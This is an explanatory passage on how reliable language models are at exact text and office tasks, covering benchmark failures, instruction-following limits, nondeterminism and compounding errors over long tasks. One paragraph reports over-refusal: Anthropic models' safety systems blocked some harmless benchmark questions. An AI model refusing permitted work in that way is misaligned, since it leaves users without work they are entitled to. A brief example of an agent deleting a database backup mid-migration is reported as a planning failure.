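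Most of these models have a setting for reasoning effort, which controls how much they write for themselves before answering. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low effort, its score on mathematical and algorithmic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, while its vision score fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. Across all 18 models, high effort added an average of 28.5 points on obeying strict instructions and 26 points on editing strings, but only 1.9 points on counting objects, because written steps don't help much if the model has misread the picture.

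Results on GDP.pdf, another visual benchmark, show a similar pattern. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Neon scores 33.4% at high effort but 28.0% at an even higher effort setting.

The amount of reasoning a model does at its "low" effort setting varies widely between models. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra wrote an average of 14 reasoning tokens per question on the exam, compared with 204 at its highest setting. Its mathematical and algorithmic score fell from 98.3% to 57.2%, and its overall score dropped below that of the older GPT-6 Astra at low effort. Gemini 4 Neon still wrote 787 reasoning tokens at low effort and lost no accuracy. Companies count these tokens differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a business can lose much of a model's reliability at exact text work by saving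 about 200 tokens per question.

### What the failures look like

About 95% of the failed attempts were wrong answers. The researchers had Claude Fable 5.2 read one failed response for each combination of model and prompt and classify the cause. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to misreading a picture. The most common misreadings were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Because Claude Fable 5.2 was one of the models tested, the researchers repeated the classification with Gemini 4 Carbon, which chose the same cause 84% of the time.

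In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, though the second judge put this at 32%. These near misses are still a problem for someone who has to use the answer, because they are hard to notice. If a model counts 41 boxes in a photograph of a storeroom when there are 42, the number looks reasonable, and the only way to catch the mistake is to count the boxes again.

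In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one it was given. For example, it gave the usual solution to a well-known riddle after the researchers changed the detail the solution depends on. The same error could matter in contract work, where a clause may look standard except for one word.

The smallest models made 111 of the 132 errors in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result step by step but then wrote a different final answer, so a reader who checked only the working would have missed the error.

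Models rarely declined to give a definite answer, but Anthropic's expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't label correct answers for doubt, so it is unclear whether the models expressed less doubt when they were right, which would make doubt a useful warning.

Refusals came only from Anthropic's models, whose safety systems sometimes blocked a harmless question. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its main score from 63.0% to 67.4%, about level with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kelly and colleagues count a refusal as a failure because the questions are benign, which is reasonable when measuring whether the job got done. But a refusal does the clerk less harm than a wrong figure, because she can see that the model didn't answer. On 2% of its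 attempts, Claude Haiku 5.5 was still reasoning when it reached the limit on how much it could write.

### Several instructions at once

Each question on the exam tests a single skill, but ordinary requests often combine several requirements. The clerk might want a letter of under 150 words that has exactly three paragraphs, includes the invoice number and doesn't mention last year's dispute. A model that can meet each of these requirements separately may still fail to meet them all at once.

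Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, asked 15 models to write short texts following one to 12 rules and checked every rule with a program. One task was to write an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no word longer than eight letters and no letter "e". GPT-5.5 did best, obeying all the rules more than half the time when given up to six, but it fell below half at seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

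Vasileva found that, within each model, failures on different rules were nearly independent. A model that obeys each of seven rules 90% of the time will therefore obey all seven about 48% of the time ($0.9^7 \approx 0.48$). Averages over all 15 models don't follow this formula. With eight rules, the models obeyed an individual rule 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time, while the formula gives less than 0.1% ($0.41^8$). The average mixes strong and weak models, and the strong ones presumably account for most of the complete successes.

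Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with rules about particular words. A model has to keep track of structure throughout the text, whereas it can usually avoid a forbidden word one choice at a time. The order of the rules made almost no difference. The ranking of the models is less certain, because three of them often failed to mark where their answer began and ended. The grading program then graded everything they wrote, including any working, which probably lowered their scores.

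The number of instructions a model can follow at once also depends on what counts as an instruction. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) used about the simplest rule possible, replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now well out of date, could follow 37 or 38 of these rules at once and still get 95% of the replacements right.

Models also often fail to follow instructions spread over a conversation. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three formatting rules over four to ten turns and checked whether the final reply obeyed them all. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 48.4% of tasks. Every task was possible, because the benchmark included only those that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight tries, so the result is another example of the gap between pass@k and pass@1.

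Xu and colleagues found little sign that the models had forgotten earlier instructions. Within the range tested, longer conversations were no harder than shorter ones, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. The models struggled because they had to satisfy several rules at once. Reasoning raised the score of one open model, Qwen3.5 27B, from 22.3% to 37.6%. Most of the other open models ran with reasoning turned off, so the average of 25.1% across all 14 models understates what they can do.

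*LIFT* (2026) gives a better idea of which rules models fail to follow. The leading models in its comparison nearly always got the document's overall structure and the number of emojis right. Their scores varied most on lists, tables, code snippets and capitalization. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 out of 1, while the other three leading models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

The best models in these tests are at least a generation behind the newest ones. GPT-5.5, the best at handling many rules, got 51.7% of the families on Humanity's First Exam completely right, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the group that includes the exam's 13 families about obeying a strict instruction. The newest models can therefore probably handle more rules at once than GPT-5.5, but those 13 families test one rule at a time, so the score doesn't show how many more.

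The measured success rate depends heavily on what checks the answers. Kutomanov describes an earlier experiment in which models had to follow ten instructions at once. Only 21.3% of the answers passed on all ten when a program checked them, compared with 65.7% when another model did. An office that uses a second model to check letters against a long list of requirements could therefore accept many that break at least one.

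### Finding an exact item in a long document

The clerk may also give the model a year's correspondence and ask what payment terms the customer agreed to in March. In early tests of this ability, researchers hid one odd sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. By 2024, most models could do that almost perfectly, so researchers made the tests harder.

In NoLiMa, a test that Kutomanov summarises, a model must answer a question using a sentence hidden in a text. The question and the sentence have no important words in common, so the model has to recognise a connection in meaning. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. At that length, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of their own accuracy on short texts.

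Another way to make the task harder is to add items that are easily confused with the right one. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) included a test called OpenAI-MRCR, which asks for one particular item out of several very similar ones in a long conversation. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, models read a stream of updates to various entries and had to give the latest value of each. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right with two entries but right less than 5% of the time with 46, even though the text was the same length. A ledger with many corrections poses the same problem, because the old values are still in the text.

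All these results are from 2024 and 2025, and current models are much better at related tasks. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on chains of ten lookups without writing out any steps, which GPT-4o could not have come close to doing. But those chains were short texts, and a model may be less accurate on a year of letters. The older tests are still a useful guide to checking a model. A search whose wording doesn't match the text, or one with several similar answers, is a much better check than asking for a sentence that stands out.

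### The jagged frontier

Language models can solve some problems that almost no one can, yet fail at others that hardly anyone finds difficult. This makes them less predictable than people, whose success at a hard task is usually good evidence that they can do an easier one. An accountant who can consolidate the books of five companies, for example, can be trusted to add up a column. Researchers call the uneven boundary between what models can and can't do the jagged frontier, a term that Dell'Acqua and colleagues used in a 2023 field experiment with knowledge workers.

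Humanity's First Exam shows that people and models find different kinds of questions hard. People did best on questions about pictures, with 84% right, and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, with 76%. Models did worst on pictures, with 83%, and best on mathematical and algorithmic questions, with 98%. The human figures include questions that the researchers later dropped, so only the order of the categories can be compared, not the percentages. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the categories people found easier tended to be harder for models.

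People made some mistakes much like a model's. When asked about an event that had never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Three of the four also added or left out a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

The contrast with advanced mathematics is starker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model scored 96.8% on single attempts at Humanity's First Exam. This is partly by design, since the exam's creators looked for questions that models fail. Even so, a person who could solve the FrontierMath problems would hardly expect to miss about three in a hundred questions on the exam.

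Models also differ in which tasks they do well. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared models on indexes that combine many benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Yet Claude Fable 5.1 got only 49.7% of the families on Humanity's First Exam completely right, compared with 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra.

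An office choosing a model to copy figures from its invoices would therefore learn more from testing models on a batch of its own invoices, running each one several times, than from a general ranking. Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains one such ranking, tested six models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's ranking, met the standard it sets for employees.

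## Why the same request can get different answers

An office can run the same batch of invoices through a model two weeks in a row and get different results without changing anything. Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software chooses tokens at random. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic adds a little more, even with the randomness turned off. The wording of a request also affects the results, and the company that runs the model may have changed something between the two runs.

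### Sampling and temperature

The network gives every possible next token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the highest scores. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, the token's probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that after "£4," the model gives "817" a 99% chance at temperature 1 and "871" the other 1%. One letter in 100 will then contain the wrong amount. Halving the temperature squares the odds, from 99:1 to 9,801:1, so the error appears in about one letter in 10,000. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero in the formula, so the software instead takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Anthropic recommends values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice questions and values near 1, its default,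 for creative work.

Random choices do little harm when one token is much more likely than the others. They matter more in longer tasks with many open choices. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-4o 41 university data-science questions 100 times each at temperature 1. They scored each response for finishing, for the right answer and for code that ran, and measured the spread of the scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The spread was 0 on easy data-preparation questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 1 on hard questions about fitting predictive models, because complete successes and failures were about equally common. GPT-4o is an old model, but a user who saw it succeed once on those questions would have had little basis for predicting the next run.

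Customers can no longer lower the temperature on many of the best models. Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus versions reject any request that changes it, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* advises removing the setting whenever a model is reasoning, and reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra.

Even when developers set the temperature to zero, the setting hasn't always taken effect. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a bug in the company's software for building agents. The software treated zero as a missing value and used Claude's default instead. That default is near 1, the maximum for Claude, so the requests ran with close to the most randomness the setting allows. Agno announced the fix in May 2026.

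### Why temperature zero still varies

The same prompt can produce different text even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. Anthropic's guide warns that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs, so the title of Agno's note is overstated. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports the same problem as recently as November 2026 and notes that many test suites still assume it doesn't occur.

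The cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so the computer has to round the result of each calculation to fit. Imagine a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of the additions changes the total by 10.

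Real formats keep more digits, but not always many more. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use. The next number it can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives a result that rounds back to 1, and so does then adding 0.0027. But adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so adding that to 1 gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078.

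A model does an enormous number of such additions for every token. The differences are tiny and usually have no effect, but they can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On a different hardware set-up, the same model with the same prompt gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two texts can diverge from there.

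A common explanation for why the order of additions changes is incomplete, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025. The explanation, which is roughly the one Yuan and colleagues give, is that models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. But when the company's researchers ran the same large multiplication on a GPU 1,000 times, the results were identical to the last bit.

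Researchers traced the variation to other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its software splits up long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. With a full batch, one part of the processor might add up all 100 numbers in a sum. With a small batch, other parts would sit idle, so the software may give five of them 20 numbers each and then combine the subtotals. Both methods would give the same total in exact arithmetic, but the processor rounds as it adds, so the results can differ slightly. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return exactly the same answers. A customer can't arrange that, because the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

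Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The researchers then rewrote the adding routines so that they always add in the same order, whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. The fix makes the server slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the new routines, about 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a widely used serving program, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes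 letting the server work at full speed, checking the tokens afterwards and going back only where a check fails, so that the slowdown mainly affects requests that need repeatable output. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving programs have begun to adopt the Thinking Machines fix. Customers of a commercial service, however, get whatever software the provider has installed.

Output can be repeatable even at temperatures above zero. Software generates random numbers from a formula with a starting value, called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed makes the sampling repeatable, while routines that do arithmetic in a fixed order make the rounding repeatable. A system needs both to repeat its output at these temperatures.

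Rounding can change scores as well as wording. Yuan and colleagues tested four small models at temperature zero under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these setups. The test has only 30 questions, so nine percentage points is fewer than three questions. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. When the researchers used a 32-bit format, which keeps more digits, the variation almost disappeared.

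This source of error is probably minor for the clerk's invoice. If the model gives the right amount a 99% probability and a wrong one 1%, a difference in the last digit of one of its internal sums won't change which is more likely. Near-ties are more common in choices of wording, where both options may be fine, as with Feynman's birthplace. In a long chain of reasoning, however, a harmless change of wording early on may lead to a different calculation later.

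### Rewording the question

Rewording a request can change a language model's answer much more than rounding does, because the model receives different tokens. If the clerk asks for "the amount due" one day and "what the customer still owes" the next, a colleague would give her the same figure both times, but a model might not.

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing only a prompt's formatting could move accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). A year later, researchers at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which altered details such as the numbers in GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Clark, in *Import AI 387*, took the results as a sign that many models had been trained on the original questions, though larger models handled the changes better. Adding an irrelevant clause could also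 shift scores considerably. For instance, a problem about the price of 12 pencils might mention that four of them are blue.

GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in a problem. If 12 pencils become 17, the right answer changes too, and a model that has memorised the old answer gets it wrong. Paraphrasing a problem keeps the right answer the same, so any change in the model's answer is harder to justify.

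Faghih and colleagues measured this on nearly 2,800 questions from four benchmarks, two on facts and two on mathematics. They had GPT-4.1-mini write several paraphrases of each question and discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. Two automatic checks then removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. The researchers gave every version to 13 models, with random sampling turned off. The newest were GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, so the results describe models that are now at least a generation old.

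Rewording barely changed average accuracy on the factual questions and lowered it by a few points on the mathematics. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across all the wordings. Its most common answer to each problem was right 93.6% of the time, so on some problems the model usually got the right answer but gave a wrong one for certain wordings.

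The averages also hide changes that cancel out. Depending on the model and benchmark, the original answer and the most common answer across all the versions got different verdicts on up to 23% of questions. In up to 47% of the sets, at least two versions got different verdicts. GPT-3.5's accuracy on one benchmark of factual questions fell by only 2.3 points, yet the verdict changed on 21.8% of them. At least a quarter of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer, because the benchmark has a third verdict, "not attempted", and GPT-3.5 got only 9.1% of the original questions right.

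Some of the paraphrases may have changed the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark, so a few paraphrases in every hundred could be bad. That is about the size of the drop in GPT-4.1's average on mathematics. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking didn't change their conclusions. Still, two requests can easily look equivalent when they aren't. If the customer has already paid part of the bill, "the invoice total" and "the amount due" are different figures, and the model would be right to give different answers.

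Rigid grading can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. A program that searches for "4,817.50" will mark "£4817.5" wrong, and a new layout in the prompt can change how the model writes a number without changing its value. This may explain some of the large swings in early tests. To avoid the problem, Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent forms, such as 0.25 and 1/4, as the same answer, and they still found plenty of disagreement. In office work, though, the format sometimes matters. If the accounts program accepts only "4817.50", a payment will fail when the model writes the correct amount in another format.

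Newer models' answers still depend on how a prompt is arranged. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, asked three models to predict how 340 Americans had answered survey questions about vaccines, given six facts about each person, such as age and education. In one comparison, the researchers kept the same six facts but moved party identification from last place to first and put the prompt in the style of a formal survey record. On confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, agreement with the real answers rose by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though the Gemini gain was too uncertain to rely on. A prompt carefully tuned for one model may need to be tuned again for another.

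### When the model or the service changes

The office will eventually have to switch models. Once Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* advises customers to test the replacement well beforehand. OpenAI also publishes shutdown dates for its older models, such as 23 July 2026 for GPT-5.1-Codex.

A replacement model may treat the same request differently. Anthropic's migration guide lists the changes from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. When a request gives no instruction about reasoning, Opus 4.8 answers immediately, but Opus 5 reasons first. The reasoning counts towards the output limit, so a limit that was generous for Opus 4.8 may be too tight for Opus 5. Opus 5 also gives longer answers by default. Instructions to double-check the work, which developers wrote for earlier models, make it check too much, and Anthropic recommends deleting them.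 These changes aren't faults, but they mean that test results from the old model don't establish that a prompt will work on the new one.

Answers can change even when the model name stays the same, because a customer's request often passes through other software on its way to the model. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, ignored one of its settings for reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models. It then began passing the setting on, so a customer who had been asking for low effort would have started getting it instead of the default, without changing the request.

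The effect on quality would depend on the model and the task, but it could be large, as it was when Gemini 4 Carbon did the mathematical and algorithmic tasks in Humanity's First Exam at low effort. A customer who saw such a drop might well conclude that the company had made the model worse, even though the model had not changed.

Providers also change how they run models already in service. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic's *Release notes* announced that text from Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others, carries a watermark. Text watermarks usually work by slightly steering the choice between tokens. This steering is unlikely to change an amount when only one is plausible, though it could change the wording around it. New hardware can also change answers, since the same calculation may round differently on another type of GPU.

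An office can catch most such changes by keeping a few dozen old invoices with known answers and rerunning them every week or so. It needs to run each one several times, or it may mistake ordinary variation for a change in the model.

### How much current models vary

Current models can still perform consistently despite these many sources of variation. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 questions about Scrum, a method of organising software projects with strict definitions and rules. They ran each model five times with each of three prompt styles, using the models' default settings. Accuracy varied little between runs for every combination of model and prompt style.

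This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the total score can stay steady while individual answers change. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each question right on every run, different questions would go wrong each time, but its score on 993 questions would have a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Vilar and colleagues' analysis of the wrong answers is more persuasive. The mistakes followed patterns, such as overlooking a restrictive word or giving a term its common workplace meaning instead of Scrum's definition. A model that makes a mistake for such a reason will probably repeat it.

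On Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were nearly all repeatable, while GPT-6 Luna's depended much more on luck. Huang and Lee found a similar gap between models on the survey questions. They ran each prompt ten times at a temperature of 0.2 and measured how well each model's answers agreed, where 1 means they were identical and 0 means they agreed no more than chance. When predicting whether people thought vaccines were safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash both scored 0.97, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60.

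An office would be unwise to judge one model's stability by that of another from the same company. Iftikhar and Rausch (2026), in *Reliability of Large Language Models for Design Synthesis*, had three older models draw up software designs from written descriptions, with three wordings of each description and ten runs per wording. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was very stable across repeated runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied a lot across both runs and wordings. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, was as stable as Claude in Huang and Lee's test, though the tasks are too different to prove that Google's models have become more stable.

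### Repeatable is not the same as correct

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was one of the two most consistent models in Huang and Lee's test, but its predictions were very inaccurate. It predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, but only 4% did. Running it ten times and taking the most common answer did not correct this, because it gave nearly the same wrong answers each time.

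Turning off the randomness with greedy decoding can make a model less accurate. Suppose a model reading an invoice gives a 60% chance to the subtotal and a 40% chance to the amount due, which is the right figure. Sampling at temperature 1 gets the amount right four times in ten, but greedy decoding gets it wrong every time. If the percentages were reversed, greedy decoding would get it right every time. Greedy decoding makes the answer repeatable, but the answer is right only if the model already gave the correct figure the higher probability.

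A clerk who ran the first invoice five times with sampling would probably see both figures and realise that something was wrong. With greedy decoding, she would see the subtotal all five times and might well take that as confirmation. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) opposes deterministic inference altogether, which according to its subtitle "kills".

A repeatable mistake is easier to investigate, since an engineer can reproduce it, change the prompt or the software, and confirm that the new version gets that case right. An auditor can also rerun last month's payroll and get the same figures. But if the model misreads the overtime rule the same way every time, the same people will be underpaid every month until somebody checks a payslip against the rule.

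## How errors build up over long tasks and repeated edits

A model might need ten small steps to produce a payslip, from looking up the hours worked to deducting the tax. If the model gets each step right 99% of the time, nearly one payslip in ten will be wrong. A job with 100 such steps will more likely than not contain a mistake, even though 99% would be an excellent score on most tests.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

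Suppose a model has the same probability $p$ of getting each step right, mistakes at different steps are independent, and the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is then $p^t$. This is the same calculation as pass^k, applied to the steps of one task instead of repeated attempts at it.

The horizon length, $H_s$, is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate $s$. Setting $p^{H_s}=s$ and taking logarithms gives

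$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

At these accuracies, cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete a task about ten times as long with the same chance of making no errors. The last column is still discouraging for anyone who wants a model to run payroll unsupervised, because even at 99.9% accuracy per step, the model can do only ten steps before the chance of an error-free result drops below 99%.

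People draw opposite conclusions from this formula. Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of language models, made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk and called models that write one token after another "doomed" on a slide. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy very valuable. Doubling the 50% horizon from one step to two requires raising accuracy from 50% to 71%, but doubling it from 32 steps to 64 requires raising accuracy by only about one point, from 97.9% to 98.9%. Progress would seem to have stalled on a chart of accuracy, even though each improvement doubled the length of the tasks the model could do.

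The assumptions are only approximately true. Some steps are harder than others, errors tend to cluster, and reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes. Accuracy may also change as a task goes on, and Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to test this.

### Keeping a running total

Their task is simple bookkeeping. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the researchers name a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right replies are 88 and then 57. The model doesn't have to plan anything or recall any facts from its training, so any failure is in what the researchers call execution, which means carrying out known steps.

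Sinha and colleagues first tested seven small and mid-sized open models, which had to answer without using reasoning tokens. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, that corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn, clearly below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even though most of the smaller ones could do a single step.

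The models could look up numbers or add two numbers almost perfectly for many turns when that was their only task. Their accuracy declined slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

The researchers scored each turn on whether the change from the previous total was right, so one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on. The conversation's growing length may have caused this, as may the buildup of the model's own mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong.

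Both the length of the conversation and earlier mistakes reduced accuracy. When every earlier reply was correct, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. The more wrong replies the researchers put in, the less accurate the models became. Conversation length had almost no effect on very large models, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. They think it happens because a model learns in training to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of errors contains more errors.

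Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of the earlier replies were wrong, even when all of them were. This may be because the training rewards right answers more than plausible continuations. It may also be because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so that reasoning can't influence later ones. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step didn't have the same benefit, as Gemma 3 models that worked this way still did worse after a history of errors.

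Asking the Gemma models to recheck their totals helped at first, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. Rechecking hardly improved the Qwen reasoning models' results, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Showing the model only the most recent turns worked better. That is safe for a running total, since the last total contains everything the model needs, but it would be risky in correspondence where a customer agreed the payment terms 40 messages ago.

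The running total is an artificial task, so the researchers also read descriptions of failed runs from three tests of agents. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the test, looked like self-conditioning. In one of these failures, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The percentages are rough estimates, because it is often a matter of opinion which step was the first mistake.

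The researchers also gave reasoning models a long list of words in a single turn and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Large models that answered without writing out any reasoning managed no more than six.

If the formula applied exactly, GPT-5's accuracy would be about 99.99% per step and Gemini's about 99.81%. A test of single steps would show little difference between them, but GPT-5 could complete 18 times as many steps as Gemini. The implied accuracies are only averages, since a model can add the numbers in groups and check its work along the way. All three models date from 2025.

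### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started an argument about what it means when a model fails at a long task. They tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing length. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved the small versions and failed the large ones, and the researchers took this as evidence that the models' reasoning was partly an illusion.

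A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with $n$ discs needs at least $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model knows the method perfectly and makes each move correctly 99.9% of the time. It would solve seven discs (127 moves) 88% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. The results would look like a sudden collapse, even though the model understood the method equally well at every size.

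Sinha and colleagues argue that this is roughly what happened, because the models followed the correct plan for many moves before going wrong, which would be odd if they didn't know it. Their own experiment partly supports them, since models failed at the running total even when given the plan. This shows that poor execution is enough to cause such failures, but not that it caused the ones on the Tower of Hanoi. There the model has to work out each move for itself, and a gap in its understanding of the method might show up only in the larger puzzles.

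How to fix the failures depends on their cause. A model that knows the method but makes mistakes applying it can write a short program to make the moves, but if it doesn't know the method, its program will be wrong too. Execution errors can also be corrected from outside the model. A system that split the puzzle into single moves and took votes on each one has since solved a version with more than a million moves.

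Agents usually have to make their own plans, and their planning sometimes goes wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs by agents using GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and the researchers lengthened them by adding necessary steps or combining several tasks. As tasks grew longer, a larger share of the failures came from bad plans and from forgetting earlier requirements. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before finishing the transfer.

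A single per-step accuracy figure can't represent a mistake like that, because every command may be correct in itself even when the order is wrong. Wang and colleagues relied on another model to classify most of the failures, though its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample of 40 runs.

### Hours of work instead of steps

Most jobs don't divide neatly into steps, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. METR runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% time horizon is defined the same way. Neither measures how long an agent can work unattended, and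 agents usually finish tasks much faster than people do.

The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and that Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the second figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do nearly everything in the test, so few tasks were hard enough to show its limit. METR (2026) had expanded the test to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

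Horizons at 80% success are far shorter than those at 50%. At about the time of Claude Opus 4.6, the longest 80% horizon was 1 hour and 10 minutes. If errors came at a constant rate, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon ($\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$), or nearly four hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

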